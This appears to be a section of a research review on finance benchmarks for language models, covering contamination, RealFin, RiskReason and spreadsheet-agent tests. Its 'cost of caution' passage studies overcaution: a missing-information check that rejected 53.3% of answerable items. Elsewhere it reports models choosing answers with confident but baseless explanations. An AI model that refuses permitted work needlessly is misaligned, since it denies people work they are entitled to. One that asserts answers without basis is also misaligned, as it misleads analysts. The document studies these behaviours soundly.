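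## Do models reason through the questions or recall them?

A model can answer a question correctly because it worked out the answer or because it saw the question in training. Benchmark makers try to rule out the second explanation, but none of their methods does so completely. Recall isn't always a fault, since finance exams require candidates to memorise a lot.

### Answers, methods and derivations

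In the textbook exercise about an investment that pays $4,600 a year for 15 years, investors require a return of 8%. A model may have memorised the answer, $39,373.60, from a solution manual. It may instead remember the formula for the value of equal yearly payments and put in the numbers. Or it may derive the formula. If *V* is the value today of *t* payments of *C* at a rate *r*, then *V*(1 + *r*) is the value if every payment came a year earlier. The two series of payments differ only at their ends, so

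*V*(1 + *r*) − *V* = *C* − *C* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Dividing both sides by *r* gives the formula.

Professional exams mainly reward remembering methods and knowing when to use them. FRM candidates must memorise formulas but don't have to derive them. From CFA Level II onwards, candidates must also recognise which method fits an unfamiliar case, and a memorised answer doesn't help with that because it works for only one question.

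Changing the exercise can show what a model remembers.

| Version of the exercise | Correct answer | Model that memorised the answer | Model that always uses the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $39,373.60 | Right | Right |
| Return of 9% instead of 8% | $37,079.17 | Wrong | Right |
| First payment today instead of in a year | $42,523.49 | Wrong | Wrong |

In the last version, every payment arrives a year earlier, so the value is 1.08 times as high. A solver who knows where the formula comes from can work this out, but a model may instead have memorised the adjusted formula.

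Even a calculation with one formula takes more than memory. *FinEval-KR* (2025), a framework for separating knowledge from reasoning in finance, divides such a calculation into recalling the formula, finding the values in the text and substituting them. A model that writes out these steps may still have memorised the whole worked solution. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) investigates whether models' recall depends more on the final answer or on the text of the reasoning.

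### How questions reach training data

Zhang and colleagues found the textbooks and solution manuals for XFinBench on public websites, where they could also be collected as training data. Mock exams are usually behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases or discussions of their questions may still have reached public training data.

Benchmarks also reuse questions from earlier benchmarks. Some questions published in FinQA in 2021 reappeared in BizBench in 2024 and, after corrections, in FinanceReasoning in 2025. A developer who removes one of these benchmarks from the training data may miss reworded copies in the other two.

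### What each defence can prove

Changing a problem's numbers protects against memorised answers, but a model can still apply a memorised method. Zhao and colleagues required this change for adapted FinanceMath problems, and templates make it automatically.

Their annotators also searched Google for copies. Such a search can prove that a copy exists, but it can't rule out copies it missed or copies that appear later.

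Questions from a new syllabus year give strong protection against memorisation only if the model's training ended before they came out. Patel and colleagues used official practice questions from 2024 for CFA Level I and from 2025 for Level II, partly to reduce contamination. Their version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so it can't have memorised questions first published in 2024. But Gemini 3.0 Pro dates from November 2025, after the questions came out. The best scores are therefore less protected against contamination than GPT-4's 73.3%. A practice pack for a new year may also reuse old questions.

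XFinBench and FinanceMath keep their test answers private. This stops developers from training on the official answer file, but the questions are public, so anyone can solve them and post the solutions.

Both teams chose their public and private sets at random, so if a model did much better on the items with public answers, leakage would be a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues sampled by exercise, which should keep the four versions of the $4,600 question in the same set. But FinanceMath has only 200 problems with public answers, so a gap of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. If a manual leaked the answers to both sets, the leak wouldn't produce a gap.

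In FinExam-10K, Lin and colleagues guard against recall more strictly by keeping both the questions and the answers of 5,088 held-out items private, so developers can't train on a published copy. However, the items come from existing preparation materials, which models may have been trained on before the benchmark existed. Ten of the 17 models also ran on online services, so the providers have received the questions, though not the answers.

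### Comparing FinExam-10K's two halves

Models that had memorised the public questions should do better on them than on the held-out ones. All 17 models did worse on the public half when all items were counted, by an average of 4.58 points, but better when only the context-complete items were counted, by an average of 2.21 points.

Neither gap is good evidence about leakage, because Lin and colleagues didn't divide the items at random. The public half contains the questions that their sources labelled as mock or practice exams, and the held-out half contains the rest.

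| | Public | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,110 | 5,088 |
| Share from CFA Level I | 61% | 33% |
| Share from the FRM exams | 15% | 35% |
| Share with complete context | 67% | 83% |

Missing cases and tables can explain why the public scores were lower. The models averaged about 83% on complete items and 44% on incomplete ones. The share of complete items was 16 percentage points lower among the public items, which would lower their average score by about 6 points.

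The mix of exams can explain most of the opposite gap, the public half's 2.21-point lead. On complete items, the models averaged 85% at CFA Level I but 76% on FRM Part II. If each exam's complete items are split between the halves in the same proportions as all its items, the mix alone gives the public half a lead of about 1.8 points. Differences between the sources could easily account for the remaining 0.4 points.

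The models' rankings on the two halves are almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.99, so developers can use the public half to compare models. Leakage could still have helped all of them about equally.

The comparison will be more useful for future models. Lin and colleagues collected these answers while building the benchmark, so the 2.21-point gap is a pre-release baseline. If a later model scores 8 points higher on the complete items in the public half, its developer may well have trained it on them.

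### Changing the questions

The most direct test for memorisation is to alter a question and see whether the model adapts. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark in two ways. One set of changes left the original method usable, and the other required a different method. Every model's score fell on the second set. Many errors came from models applying a technique learned in training without checking whether it still fitted. Showing them the original problem and its solution could make these errors worse.

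*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) inserted irrelevant sentences with numbers into mathematics problems, and models often used those numbers in their calculations. When the researchers removed the question and left only the facts, GPT-4o still gave the right answer 36.6% of the time, with the same reasoning as before. The researchers suspect that the training data contained very similar problems, but the model may also have guessed some of the missing questions. If a problem gives a deposit, an interest rate and a number of years, the question is probably how much interest the deposit earns.

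These results are about mathematics and mostly older models. None of the main finance benchmarks reports scores on the same questions before and after a change to their numbers or wording, although smaller studies may have done so. Even *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), which tests models on real credit card agreements, relies on mathematics research for its claim that models reuse old solutions when the assumptions change.

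The closest evidence from finance is that models scored lower on FinMathBench when they had to solve for an unusual variable. They may have been relying on memorised methods, but rearranging a formula also adds a step, which could itself lower scores.

### RealFin: removing a necessary fact

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, took questions in the style of the CFA exams and China's CPA accounting exam and removed information needed to reach a single answer. A careful solver should notice that information is missing, but a model that matches familiar patterns may answer anyway.

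The benchmark has 1,178 original questions and 842 revised ones. Two annotators with backgrounds in finance made the revised questions by removing economic assumptions, valuation methods, contract terms or the applicable accounting standard. Each then checked that the other's questions still made sense but no longer had a unique answer.

One original question is about a five-year government bond whose yield will fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) over six months. In the revised version, the bond pays no coupons, trades above its face value and is expected to return close to zero. The solver must say whether its yield will fall by 10, 20, 25 or 30 basis points.

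The answer depends on the starting yield, which the question doesn't give. A bond without coupons that trades above face value has a negative yield, *y*. For its price to be the same six months later, when its yield is *y*′, we need

(1 + *y*′)^4.5 = (1 + *y*)^5

so *y*′ is about 1.11 times *y*. A starting yield of −0.9% gives a fall of about 10 basis points, −1.8% gives 20, −2.25% gives 25 and −2.7% gives 30. Every option is right for some bond.

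GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100. Its explanation was that 10 or 20 would not be enough and 30 would be too much, but it had no basis for either claim. It may have recalled the 25 from the original question, or it may have guessed.

Dai and colleagues then replaced the option marked correct with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini responded that it couldn't answer the question but chose 20. The table gives the results for all five general-purpose models.

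| Model | English, original | English, revised | English, none of the above | Chinese, revised | Chinese, none of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 89.6% | 70.1% | 80.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6% | 89.0% | 68.2% | 68.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4% | 88.8% | 59.9% | 92.0% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 80.0% | 36.2% |

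The scores for revised questions measure how often a model chose the option in the answer key, even though the question no longer justified it. A model that always refused to answer would score zero, so a high score doesn't mean that a model noticed the missing information.

Scores fell by 16 to 29 points in English and 36 to 47 points in Chinese when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. Dai and colleagues conclude that models often rely on a familiar assumption instead of reasoning from the facts they have.

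### What RealFin shows about pattern matching

The drop shows that many of the models' answers depended on having a plausible option to choose. It is weaker evidence that they had memorised the questions, because a model could also match the answer key by making the same assumption as the exam writer, such as that a Chinese accounting question follows Chinese standards. Exam candidates make such assumptions too, often reasonably.

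Some revised questions also seem to have a clear answer. One asks at what level a partnership with pass-through taxation pays tax. By definition, only the individual partners pay, so no information is missing. If "none of the above" replaces the option for individual partners, it becomes the correct answer because the other options are wrong, so choosing it doesn't show whether a model can recognize missing information.

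The bond question has the opposite problem. "None of the above" isn't strictly correct, because 10, 20 and 30 could each be right. An option such as "cannot be determined" would make the question a better test.

For eight open models, Dai and colleagues also checked whether the explanation named the missing information.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" (English) | Named what was missing (English) | Chose it (Chinese) | Named it (Chinese) |
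|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% | 77.7% | 41.1% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% | 84.6% | 1.1% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% | 61.7% | 5.1% |

Fin-R1-7B, a small finance model trained to reason, did best. Its answers to tax questions, for example, included the need for a comparable market price. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B usually chose the right option without giving the right reason.

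But the prompt required an answer and a short explanation of why it was correct, with no instruction to look for missing information. This encouraged the models to defend a choice. A fairer test would let them respond that a question has no definite answer and request the information they need.

RealFin also reports exactly the same scores for GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1-32B on the revised and "none of the above" questions in both languages, which may mean that the researchers entered one set of results more than once. DianJin-R1-32B's score on the revised Chinese questions is 77.7% in the main text but 93.8% in the appendix. RealFin is therefore better evidence that models often answer when they shouldn't than of exactly how often they do.

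### The cost of caution

A model that refuses too often is also of little use. Lin and colleagues tested a check for missing information on 1,199 FinExam-10K items. The check caught 595 of the 599 items that lacked a necessary case or table, but it also rejected 320 of the 600 answerable ones, or 53.3%.

| | Answers every item | Answers only accepted items |
|---|---|---|
| Items answered | 1,199 | 284 |
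| Correct answers | 690 | 244 |
| Wrong answers | 509 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 85.9% |

The check prevented 469 wrong answers but also blocked 446 correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the check raises the score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.95 points. An ordinary benchmark deducts nothing for wrong answers, so a model gets the highest score by guessing rather than declining.

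A wrong valuation may harm an analyst much more than a request for more information, so a cautious model could be useful. But this check would probably perform worse in ordinary use, where fewer questions are incomplete. About a quarter of the items in the full benchmark lack context. At the same rejection rates, about 61% of the questions rejected there would be answerable, compared with 35% in the sample.

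## What do current scores say about professional ability?

The exam benchmarks mostly ask for one answer at a time. In financial work, someone must often calculate a figure, then decide whether it breaks a limit and what to do about it. Yousefi and colleagues designed RiskReason to test the calculation and the decision together. They wrote its 205 problems by hand, using invented figures. The 175 Standard problems involve one or a few risk mechanisms, and the 30 Long-horizon problems link several, so that each result changes the next step.

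One example uses the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it could lose in a crisis. A bank with $50 million of such assets and $45 million of possible outflows has a ratio of 50 / 45, or 111%. A downgrade then makes $8 million of the assets ineligible, and the ratio falls to 42 / 45, or 93%, below the 100% that international rules normally require. A model that uses the right formula with the old $50 million will wrongly answer that the bank meets the requirement.

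### A linked problem

In one Long-horizon problem, a bank has $100 million of assets, $10 million of equity and $3 million of cash. It has borrowed $38 million against $50 million of bonds, whose price falls by about 4% for each percentage point rise in interest rates. Rates rise by one point, and the lender increases its haircut (the share of the collateral's value it won't lend against) from 20% to 25%. The bank must keep at least $1 million in cash, and its assets must not exceed 12 times its equity.

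| Step | Calculation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the bonds | 50 × 4 × 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Collateral the lender now requires | 38 / 0.75 | 50.67 |
| Cash the bank must pay the lender | 50.67 − 48 | 2.67 |
| Borrowing to restore the minimum cash | 1 − (3 − 2.67) | 0.67 |
| Assets divided by equity | 98.67 / 8 | 12.33 |
| New equity needed | (98.67 − 12 × 8) / 11 | 0.24 |

The loss on the bonds alone pushes the bank over the leverage limit, and borrowing to restore its cash makes the breach worse. The last step divides by 11 because each new dollar of equity raises permitted assets by $12 but also adds $1 to actual assets.

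OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave all 11 required figures correctly and passed. One wrong figure would have meant a fail, so the rule is harsh on long answers. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each figure right would pass only about 90% of 11-figure problems.

| Model | Overall | Standard | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
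| GPT-6 Sol | 87.3% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.4% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.9% | 82.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 44.9% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 44.9% | 49.7% | 16.7% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 28.8% | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 6.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the leading models did about as well on linked problems as on Standard ones, while nearly all the small models did much worse on the linked ones. On Standard problems, pass rates depended more clearly on the number of required outputs than on the length of the chain. Across all 11 models, the pass rate was 64.9% on problems with one to three outputs and 47.1% on those with ten or more. The all-or-nothing rule would produce some of that difference by itself.

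### Correct figures and wrong decisions

Yousefi and colleagues read some of the failed answers. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly calculated that a borrower's probability of default would reach 23.62% under stress. The threshold for closer monitoring was 15%, but Gemini compared it with the unstressed probability of 13.39% and reported no breach. GPT-6 Sol and Luna calculated that a bank's core capital was falling, yet accepted a claim that the bank was strengthening its capital.

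Phi-4 recommended asset sales to repair a bank's capital ratio, but the sales would have left the ratio at about 5.61%, below the required 6%. In another problem, DianJin matched 24 of the 25 graded fields but gave the amount the company could pay out as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million.

Other failures would matter much less to a risk manager. In one problem, Claude followed the flow of payments correctly but failed because of signs and the way it wrote percentages. The pass rate counts this the same as an unlawful payout. The researchers didn't review every failure equally closely, so these cases don't show how often each kind occurs.

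Some of the reference answers are also in doubt. The researchers' audit flags nine problems, or 4% of the set. Five depend on a convention, such as how to define leverage, three need their numbers rechecked, and one may have a tolerance problem. Claude used a simple average to measure how much a price moves each day and answered 50.27. The reference answer of about 50.81 uses a different kind of averaging that the question doesn't clearly specify. None of the language models passed a problem on choosing a statistical model, but its reference answer is one of the three that need rechecking.

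### How much a small lead means

Claude's lead over Astra is smaller than the number of disputed problems. The two models had the same result, pass or fail, on 189 of the 204 problems graded for both. Claude alone passed ten, and Astra alone passed five.

Only those 15 problems distinguish the two models. If the models were equally good, each of the 15 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time. The same test for Claude and Sol, with a split of ten to four, gives about 18%. If the same pattern held, the benchmark would have to be nearly three times as long before chance became an unlikely explanation for Claude's lead over Astra.

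Larger gaps are more informative. Claude passed 21 more problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if the two models' passes overlapped as little as the totals allow, Claude would have passed 41 problems that Gemini failed, and Gemini 20 that Claude failed. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. But this calculation accounts only for chance, not for how the models were tested and graded. Each model made a single attempt, the instructions varied between models, and the researchers regraded some models' answers under more flexible rules.

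A very large benchmark has the opposite problem, because it can detect leads too small to matter. On the 7,625 context-complete items in FinExam-10K, Lin and colleagues report 95.96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.32% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of 49 questions. Since every model missed the same 47 items, there are at most 571 items that one of the two got right and the other got wrong. Even with 571 such items, chance would produce a lead this large less than 5% of the time. The lead is probably real for these questions and settings, but two-thirds of a percentage point is a poor reason to choose one model over the other.

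### Models trained for finance

Developers have trained several smaller models specifically on financial material, but none scores close to the leading general models on FinExam-10K. However, the general models ranked near these finance models are also larger than most of them. The table shows scores on the context-complete items.

| Model | Training | Size (billion parameters) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
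| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 120 | 85.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 20 | 79.4% |
| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | Finance | 8 | 77.6% |
| Fin-o1-14B | Finance | 14 | 74.5% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | Finance | 32 | 72.9% |
| Fin-R1-7B | Finance | 7 | 59.0% |
| Hawkish-8B | Finance | 8 | 56.5% |

The best finance model has 8 billion parameters and scores within 2 points of a general model more than twice its size. It also beats a finance model four times its size, so the training method matters.

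A fairer test compares a finance model with the general model it came from. DianJin-R1-7B, for example, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In RiskReason, DianJin passed 14 problems and Qwen2.5 passed 13. He, Gu and colleagues found a larger effect in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), where models had to find errors in financial documents. DianJin scored 15.8 out of 100, compared with 9.9 for Qwen2.5, but Fin-R1, another finance model, scored only 3.2. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 40.0.

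Finance training may improve a model's written analysis more than its ability to find and correct errors. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the work behind Chinese research reports. The finance-trained Fin-R1 scored 73.7 for written analysis, compared with 57.9 for Qwen3-8B, but only 22.8 for finding and correcting errors, compared with Qwen's 38.7. Language models graded the analysis, so some of Fin-R1's lead there may come from sounding like an analyst.

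Training on the task itself helped more reliably. In the study by He and colleagues, Qwen3-14B gained 10.7 points after training on error detection. None of these studies includes a finance model known to be as large as the leading general ones, so they can't show whether specialised training would improve the best models.

### A profile instead of a total

Two models with the same total score can be good at different things. In RiskReason, Phi-4 and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model each passed 92 problems, but only 64 of those problems were the same. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the total with a profile of skills, using cognitive diagnosis, a method from educational testing.

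They took 70 concepts from China's accounting exam, such as leases and working capital, and had experts write three questions on each. The method starts from two tables. One records which model answered which question correctly, and the other records which concepts each question tests. A program then looks for a small number of hidden skills that explain both tables at once:

*X* ≈ *EU* and *Q* ≈ *EV*

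*X* is the table of answers and *Q* is the table of concepts. *E* describes how much each question draws on each hidden skill, *U* how strong each model is in each skill, and *V* how the skills relate to the concepts. Combining *U* and *V* gives an estimate of how well each model has mastered each concept.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k both scored 84%. According to their profiles, Gemini was stronger on leases and contingent liabilities, while Doubao was stronger on long-term investment and financing decisions. A firm that needs help with lease accounting would find the profiles more useful than the overall scores.

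However, three questions per concept are too few to support such a detailed profile. A model with the same 84% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right on about 59% of the concepts, or 41 of the 70, and miss at least one question on the other 29. It would appear to have strengths and weaknesses even though its chance of success was the same on every concept.

The mastery counts are also hard to reconcile with the scores. The method credits GLM4 with 40 mastered concepts and Doubao with 34, although GLM4 answered only 63% of questions correctly and Doubao got only about 34 wrong. If each question tested one concept, Doubao's errors could have affected at most 34 concepts, leaving at least 36 with three correct answers. Kuang and colleagues averaged ten answers per question, so the counts needn't match exactly, but GLM4's higher count is a reason for caution. They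 also limited answers to 64 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

A larger test can support a simpler profile of scores by subject. Lin and colleagues compared only the 15 subjects with at least 150 held-out questions each. A score of 90% on 150 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

### The same models on company accounts

If exam scores are a good predictor of performance at work, models should rank similarly on exams and on professional tasks. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several of the FinExam-10K models on full-length financial statements from Chinese companies. The model must find the right figures in thousands of words of accounts, then calculate either one measure or a whole table of them.

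Some measures need figures from several reports. Chinese companies' interim reports give totals since the start of the year, so calculating profit for the last 12 months takes three reports. If a company earned 100 last year, 40 of it in the first half, and 55 in the first half of this year, its profit for the last 12 months is 55 + 100 − 40 = 115.

| Model | FinExam-10K, complete items | One measure, formula given | One measure, no formula | Table, formulas given | Table, no formulas |
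|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% | 48.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.0% | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |
| Fin-o1-14B | 74.5% | 28.2% | 18.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 72.9% | 41.3% | 32.4% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 59.0% | 10.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

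Scores on both the exam questions and the accounts questions separate the four large models from the three small finance models. Among the large models, exam rank is a poor guide to rank on the accounts questions. DeepSeek came second on the exam questions but last of the four on every type of accounts question. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.5 answered the exam questions with reasoning switched off and the accounts questions with it on.

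The exam scores also make the small models look closer to the large ones than they are on the accounts. Fin-o1 got three-quarters of the complete exam items right but completed almost none of the tables. Multiple-choice questions are short and can be guessed, while a table earns credit only if every value is correct.

The scores don't establish Tong and colleagues' conclusion that producing a table uses up a model's reasoning capacity. A table contains nearly eight values on average, and one mistake makes the whole table count as wrong. With the formulas given, Gemini's score fell from 79.6% to 70.7%, which is a small drop under such strict scoring.

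Without the formulas, Gemini's score on tables fell by almost half, so knowing how to define a financial measure is a large part of this work. Exams do test that knowledge, but the definitions here follow Chinese accounting standards, which most CFA and FRM questions wouldn't cover.

These scores depend heavily on whether the answers were checked. Gemini completed 70.7% of the tables with formulas on the test set, which experts audited, but 26.6% on a separate development set without that audit. Many of the automatically generated answer keys are probably wrong.

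### Reviewing and correcting documents

Analysts also check other people's work. He and colleagues inserted 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and measured both recall, the share of errors found, and precision, the share of reported errors that were real. The overall score, called F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48.3, and the human reviewers scored 63.6. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required financial reasoning, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a table, while the reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of all the errors GPT-4o reported were real, compared with 85% of those the reviewers reported.

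GPT-4o is an old model, and it wrote the errors it was looking for, which may have helped it. The human result still shows that professionals miss many errors. Few of the finance benchmarks compare models with professionals, and RiskReason has no human scores at all.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on newer models. GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o on the 2025 mock CFA exams. It also did better on all three types of research-report task, but its lead varied greatly, from 22 points on correcting errors (64.4 to 42.4) to 9 points on written analysis and only 5 points on retrieving and calculating data. The 19 models were generally better at explaining what was wrong with a passage than at writing the correct version.

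### Spreadsheets and agents

The most realistic tests give the model tools and ask for a finished product. *FinProBench* (2026) argues that finance benchmarks rarely do this, although analysts produce research reports and valuation models. FinMaster, an earlier test based on financial workflows, covers a wide range of tasks, but Zhu and colleagues criticise its limited checks of reliability.

*Finch* (2025) tests workflows drawn from real company emails and spreadsheets, and even the strongest systems completed fewer than half of them. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests core tasks of financial analysts. At the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.4%, compared with 82.9% on RiskReason. Models improved quickly on an earlier version of the test. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), they did best at simple retrieval, which analysts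 find easy but time-consuming.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and Chaudhary, 2026) uses tasks designed with 502 investment bankers that take a banker up to 21 hours. The model must search a data room and produce spreadsheets, slides and reports. One common failure is inconsistency between the files, which a single exam question can't reveal.

Models score lowest when they must build a spreadsheet from scratch. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 such tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. A spreadsheet passes only if it gives every required answer correctly and meets nearly all the applicable quality criteria, such as stating units and keeping assumptions in one place. The best of more than 20 agents passed 16% of the tasks.

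One task requires an agent to produce ten years of daily accounts for a company, a valuation and answers to 130 questions. Some costs average $100 a day but occur only on weekdays, so the agent must enter 100 × 7 / 5 = $140 for each weekday. An agent that enters $100 will understate the cost every week and carry the error into all later balances. Only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly, and its spreadsheet still failed on quality.

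None of these steps requires financial knowledge beyond what the exams cover. Poeltl and colleagues attribute most numerical errors to misread instructions or poor professional judgement. One agent, for example, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month.

### What a pass implies

Exams are useful evidence of a person's professional ability. A candidate who passes all three CFA levels has shown knowledge that the job requires, and someone who can't explain how bond prices respond to interest rates shouldn't manage a bond portfolio. The results with and without formulas suggest that models need such knowledge too.

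An exam doesn't have to test everything an employer wants, because people who pass can usually also keep track of a project for a week, notice that a salary bill has doubled, and ask a colleague when an instruction is unclear. Charterholders also have the work experience that the charter requires. A model can pass the exam without any of this, and the spreadsheet results are evidence that models with good exam scores do lack some of these abilities.

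The work tests may be too strict for their 16% score to show how much of the job an agent can do. A spreadsheet that fails one requirement may still save an analyst a day, and many human spreadsheets would fail the same criteria. But this doesn't make the exam score a good forecast of professional ability, since an analyst who has to find the one wrong cell in ten years of daily accounts may not save any time.

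Researchers could test the forecast directly by giving charterholders and several models the same exam and the same spreadsheet tasks, with the same tools and marking. They could then compare the two groups on how well exam scores predict the quality of the work and how long a reviewer takes to make each spreadsheet usable.
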